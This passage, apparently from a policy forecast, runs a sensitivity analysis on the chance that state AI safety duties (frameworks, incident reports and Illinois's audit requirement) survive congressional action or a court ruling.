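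Whether Congress acts at all matters less. Raising the probability of no statute from 45 to 65 percent, and adjusting the other three outcomes in proportion, raises the total only from about 69 to 73 percent. The court ruling has a slightly larger effect. Raising its probability across its range, from 5 to 20 percent, lowers the total from about 74 to 66 percent.

The audit is the most vulnerable of the three duties because only Illinois requires it. Without the audit, the estimate would be about 80 percent, since California, New York and Illinois all require frameworks and incident reports, and a challenger would have to defeat all three laws to end those duties. If a second state adopted an audit requirement in 2027, the audit duty would become much less vulnerable before the first Illinois audit was due.
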